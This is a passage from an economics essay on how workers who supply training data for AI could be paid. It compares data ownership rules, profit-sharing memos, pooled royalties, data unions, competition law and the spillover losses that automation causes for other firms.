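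- **Collective ownership.** The workers negotiate as a union. If the talks fail, the employer has no workers and no data.

The two equal workers from the earlier example each produce 10 and get half of whatever there is to share. The system copies the better worker, so one complete record makes it as good as two records would. The table shows the second period if both workers have revealed everything, for a system of quality 6 (worse than a worker) and one of quality 12 (better).

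| Who controls the data | Reason to hide knowledge | Pay per worker (quality 6) | Pay per worker (quality 12) | Total output (quality 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ban) | No | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Employer | Yes | 2 | 0 | 24 |
| Each worker | No | 2 | 0 | 24 |
| Workers jointly | No | 5 | 6 | 24 |

A ban restores the old wage but gives up the 4 units of extra output that the better system would bring.

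Individual ownership removes the reason to hide knowledge, because the employer can't use a worker's own data against that worker if the two fail to agree. But the employer can still use the colleague's data. Neither worker's data adds anything once the employer has the other's, so neither worker can charge for it alone, and both later earn the same as if the employer owned everything. If each worker's data instead added 6 to the system's quality, each would earn 4, still less than under a ban.

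Cullen and colleagues prove that individual ownership can leave workers worse off than a ban, even when the workers have all the bargaining power. Their proof requires at least three equal workers. With only two, the employer pays more in the first period, because hiring the second worker makes the first one's data replaceable. In this example, that raises each worker's two-period total to 8.5, still below the 10 they would get under a ban.

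Under collective ownership, the employer has no fallback if negotiations fail, so the whole output of 24 is open to negotiation and each worker gets 6. The employer also gains, keeping 12 instead of the 10 it would have under a ban. It may even do better than if it owned the data. In the earlier example where both workers hid what they knew, the employer earned 15.2 over the two periods, compared with the 20 it would earn under collective ownership.

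This result holds only if the union can take the data away. Once a model has learned from the records, deleting them changes little, so an agreement would have to require the employer to switch the system off or keep paying. Cullen and colleagues also point out that highly skilled workers contribute more valuable data and may not want an equal split. They add that employers can claim some of the credit because they supply the equipment.

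Expert contractors already have something close to individual ownership, but vendors can easily replace anyone who asks for more.

Workers seem to prefer individual ownership. Cullen and colleagues asked participants who had watched the video about training data what they thought of each rule. The text of the 2025 draft puts support for individual ownership at about 70%, but its chart shows 64%, with 46% for collective ownership and 46% for a ban. Collective ownership also had the most opponents, at 17%. Participants may have been put off by its description, which said that colleagues would have to agree on a price and then decide how to split the money. The descriptions quoted in the draft don't mention that one person's sale can lower another's pay.

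### A share of later profits

In the summer of 2021, a memo called "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers" circulated among the leaders of Anthropic, then a few months old. The memo became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors whose books the company had downloaded. According to RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), the memo proposed that Anthropic treat a trained model rather like a company, in which the people who supplied its data would hold shares in proportion to their contributions. Companies would do this voluntarily at first, and it would later become a norm and then a legal right. The memo called the result "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age".

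RadicalxChange, which campaigns for shared ownership of data, has given two accounts of who wrote the framework. *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026) credits Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. RadicalxChange's other essay says the author is unknown and that Amodei and two colleagues wrote comments in the margins. Amodei thought the industry might eventually reach such an arrangement, but only after much hostility, and warned that collective action problems or blunt government action could prevent it.

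No AI company has adopted the plan. RadicalxChange argues that none can afford to pay for data while its competitors train on the same material for free. That is a good explanation for books and web pages, but not for new expert work, which developers already spend billions of dollars on. A developer that offered experts a share of profits would compete with others that pay only wages, so it would gain only if experts accepted lower wages in return or produced better data.

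The shares might also be small. If a developer put 5% of a $1 billion annual profit into a pool for 100,000 contributors, each would get $500 a year, about what six hours of work pays at Mercor's average rate. A developer making a loss would pay nothing, so many contractors who need to cover their rent would probably choose the six hours' pay instead.

An equal split would also do little to improve quality. If one expert's extra care raised the developer's profit by $1,000, the pool would grow by $50, but the expert would get only a twentieth of a cent. To reward care, the developer would have to measure what each person contributed.

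Writers have received some money, but not a share of a model's profits. The *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California puts the one-off payment for pirated copies in the Bartz case at about $3,000 per work before costs. Licensing can bring in much less. According to the newsletter Humane Ingenuity, one author expected AI royalties of about $25 per title for a year from one publisher and under $100 from another.

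### New rights and adjusted contracts

*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) proposes a "learnright", an exclusive right to license a work for AI training. Copyright holders would own this right and would not have to prove that training infringes their existing rights. It would help a novelist who has kept the copyright but do little for a contractor who signs over all rights in advance. An employee's learnright would probably belong to the employer.

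*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) includes intellectual property protection for workers' expertise among nine possible policies. Such a right could cover know-how that copyright doesn't. But if each worker held the right separately, workers with similar expertise could still undercut one another.

Another approach leaves the original contract in place and lets workers claim more money later. EU copyright law has a "best-seller" rule, under which authors can ask for additional pay if their work turns out to be worth far more than they received for it. Rättzén (2025), in *Bridging the Workers' Data Value Gap in the Age of Corporate Automation*, argues that the rule could sometimes cover employees and contractors whose reports or designs a company uses to train AI. It applies only to work that copyright protects, so it wouldn't cover a log of mouse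 clicks. It also excludes computer programs, which are some of the most useful training data.

Rättzén also looks to patent law, which in some countries entitles employees to extra pay for valuable inventions. In one British case, Ian Shanks invented a glucose-testing device while working for a Unilever company in 1982, and the patents later earned Unilever about £24 million. He filed a claim in 2006 but did not win until 2019, when he was awarded £2 million. Shanks could point to specific patents and the fees they had earned, but an accountant whose corrections went into a model along with thousands of others would have much more trouble proving what they were worth.

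### Why individual shares are hard to calculate

If two workers supply equivalent data, removing either one's data leaves the model no worse. Measuring each contribution by how much worse the model gets without it would therefore give both workers a share of zero, even though the system couldn't exist without at least one of them.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this problem. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add when they join the group, taken over every possible order of joining. Whichever of the two workers joins first adds everything and the other adds nothing, so each gets half.

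An exact calculation for a large group is impossible in practice. Thirty contributors can form more than a billion different groups, and the developer would have to train and test a model for each. The formula also rewards cheating. If one of the two workers submits the same data under two names, that worker's share rises from a half to two thirds.

Statistical shortcuts can estimate each example's influence without retraining the model, but they also require a lot of computing and can be inaccurate. RadicalxChange reports a suggestion by Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez to divide the money among kinds of contributors instead of pricing every item. Scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as data grows, would help set the total, and the proportions in which the developer mixes its data sources would help divide it.

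This is much more practical, but the proportions could be a poor guide to the value of expert work. A thousand rubrics are a tiny fraction of a large model's training data, even if they produce most of its improvement in one field. The developer also chooses the mixture, and might choose differently if that determined whom it had to pay. Each profession would still have to divide its share among its members.

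A public fund doesn't require such a calculation. RadicalxChange describes a US Senate bill by Bernie Sanders that would move half of the equity of large AI developers into a fund that pays every American a dividend. The dividend would compensate workers who lose their jobs without having sold any data, but it would pay nothing to a labeller in Nairobi and wouldn't reward careful work.

### Pooled royalties

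Organizations such as ASCAP license the music of many songwriters together and divide the fees, so songwriters rarely negotiate with individual radio stations. *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for people whose work trains AI.

In their mathematical model, many creators choose how much effort to put into their work, and a single AI developer buys the work. Because the works overlap, each sale gives the developer part of what it would have learned from the others, so more overlap means lower prices. The developer ends up with data exactly half as informative as would be best for society. Part of this shortfall probably comes from having only one buyer, since a single large buyer often gains by holding prices down even when sellers offer completely different things.

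The effect is worst for original creators, whose effort falls by nearly half, while creators who mostly follow the crowd barely change theirs. Professional training data could therefore contain too little material on rare exceptions.

Farboodi and colleagues propose that the pool charge developers a high fixed fee for access and a low fee for each additional piece of data, so that developers have little reason to train on less data. The pool would pay creators according to how much developers used their work, minus a small deduction that funds a bonus for originality. Most members would lose from the deduction and might vote to abolish it, so Farboodi and colleagues consider giving more votes to creators of unusual work. The design is preliminary and assumes the pool knows each creator's costs and can measure originality.

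### Data as labour

A 2018 article by Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, proposed paying people for the data they give technology companies. It suggested that unions could negotiate the price of their members' data and check its quality.

In *Is Data Labor?*, Jonker distinguishes two ideas of work. In everyday thinking, work takes effort and matters to other people, so the data someone leaves behind while browsing hardly seems to count. Labour law is more concerned with whether people need protection from a stronger party in a negotiation. Writing a rubric is work in both senses. An employee makes no extra effort to produce recorded keystrokes but may lose pay because of them, so they are harder to classify.

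Groups can sell data through organizations such as cooperatives and data trusts. A cooperative's members own it and vote on its deals. In a data trust, a trustee manages the data and has a legal duty to act in the members' interests. Driver's Seat, a US cooperative founded in 2019, pooled data from ride-hailing drivers' phones to show the drivers what they really earned, and sold analyses to city agencies.

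Members can also stop supplying data, which researchers call a data strike. They can give it to a competitor instead, or deliberately spoil it, though spoiling it may breach a contract. A few hundred people can hardly damage a model's general ability in English, which comes from the work of millions of writers. Workers could have far more influence in a specialty where only ten people can judge whether the model's answers are right, particularly if a developer needs them to test it before release.

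Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want journalists, researchers and other producers of information to negotiate through trusted organizations. The organizations would bargain over payment, what a developer may use the data for and what the developer must report. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition between sellers pushes its price towards zero, which gives people less reason to produce it.

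Vincent and colleagues also expect people with a stake in the result to produce better data. Cullen and colleagues' model partly supports this, because workers who bargain jointly no longer gain by hiding what they know. A stake is less likely to prevent careless work if a large group splits the money equally.

### Competition law

In the US, employees can bargain together without breaking competition law, but freelancers who agree on a price may be guilty of price-fixing. In 1983, about 100 lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, DC refused new cases until the city raised their hourly fees. The city gave in, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott was illegal. Lawyers who jointly refused to write rubrics for less than $400 an hour would face a similar risk.

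US law is not entirely settled on whether independent contractors can bargain as a group. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that jockeys in Puerto Rico could strike over pay even if they were independent contractors, because they were selling their labour. Data workers could make the same argument, but a vendor might reply that the workers run small businesses selling a product. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines are more permissive and allow people who work alone to bargain collectively if their situation is comparable to that of employees. This includes people who find work through digital platforms.

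RadicalxChange wants the US Congress to create an explicit antitrust exemption for groups that negotiate with large AI developers, with binding arbitration if the talks fail. Farmers have had a similar exemption since 1922. The Trump administration's legislative framework for AI also recommends letting rights holders negotiate together. An exemption that covered only rights holders would leave out contractors who have already signed their rights away.

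### Sellers outside the group

A legal group can still fail if too many people sell without it. In the earlier example, a developer needed data from any 50 of 1,000 financial advisers, so a boycott would work only if at least 951 refused. A cooperative could have members promise in advance to sell only through it, but it would still need nearly the whole profession to join.

When every person's knowledge is essential, workers who sell separately can instead ask for too much. Suppose a system has a quality of 12 if three workers all contribute and is useless if any one refuses. Under the same bargaining rule as before, each worker would get 8, leaving the employer with 12 of the total output of 36. The employer wouldn't build the system, because it would keep 15 without it. A union bargaining for all three would get 18 and leave the employer with 18, so everyone would gain from building the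 system.

Sellers abroad limit what a national group can charge. If British engineers will check a calculation for $80 an hour, a group of American engineers can't charge much more for the same work. A national group has more bargaining power when it sells local knowledge, such as how a particular US tax office treats an unusual deduction.

Synthetic data, which models produce themselves, sets another limit. In Scale AI's medical experiment, machine-written rubrics worked about as well as human ones if the machine could see a good reference answer. A group of doctors might therefore get a high price for reference answers but not for rubrics. *Market Design for AI* assumes that synthetic data adds no new information and that models therefore deteriorate without human work. This is too pessimistic for programming, where running a model's code provides information the model didn't have.

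Even a group that controls all the data may have to lower its price. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp show that a data seller competes with its own future sales. A developer that expects the group to sell the same data more cheaply next year can wait. The group could promise not to cut the price, but it could easily break the promise by selling a slightly altered version that is just as useful.

### Losses that fall on other firms

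A deal that satisfies an employer and all its workers can still harm other businesses. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a sector whose workers buy some of its products. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces every firm's sales. The firm that dismissed them keeps the whole saving in wages but bears only part of the loss in sales.

Suppose a worker earns $100 for a task that AI can do for $30. If dismissed, the worker recovers 30% of the lost income through a new job or benefits. Workers spend half of their income in the sector, so its sales fall by $35. If the sector has ten equal firms, the one that automated the task saves $70 and loses $3.50 in sales, while its nine rivals together lose $31.50.

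Each further task is harder to automate. If the extra cost rises steadily from zero for the first task to $100 for the last, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, although every firm would make more profit if they all stopped at 35%. No firm gains by stopping early, whatever the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that firms would break any voluntary agreement to hold back, and that only a tax on automation would solve the problem. In this example, the tax would be $31.50 per task.

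The same reasoning applies to a firm that bargains with its own workers. A union can demand money for its members' data and jobs, but neither side has a reason to count the $31.50 that rivals lose. If the firm pays a fixed sum for the data, it will still automate just as much.

A payment for every lost job would instead act like a tax. If every firm had to pay $35 for each task it automated, its saving on that task would fall by half and displaced workers would have more to spend. Each firm would automate about 33% of its tasks, close to the level that was best for all the firms together without the payment. But unions would have to win this payment at every firm, since a firm without it would still automate about two thirds of its tasks.

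The size of the problem depends on how much of their pay workers spend in their own sector. Half may be realistic for a very broad sector, but radiologists spend very little of their pay on scans. If the share were 1%, each firm would automate only about 0.6 percentage points more than was best for all of them, compared with 31.5 points if the share were 50%. The argument therefore matters little for a single profession and much more if AI replaces workers across most of the economy at once. Even then, the lost sales would be small if displaced workers soon found other jobs at similar pay.
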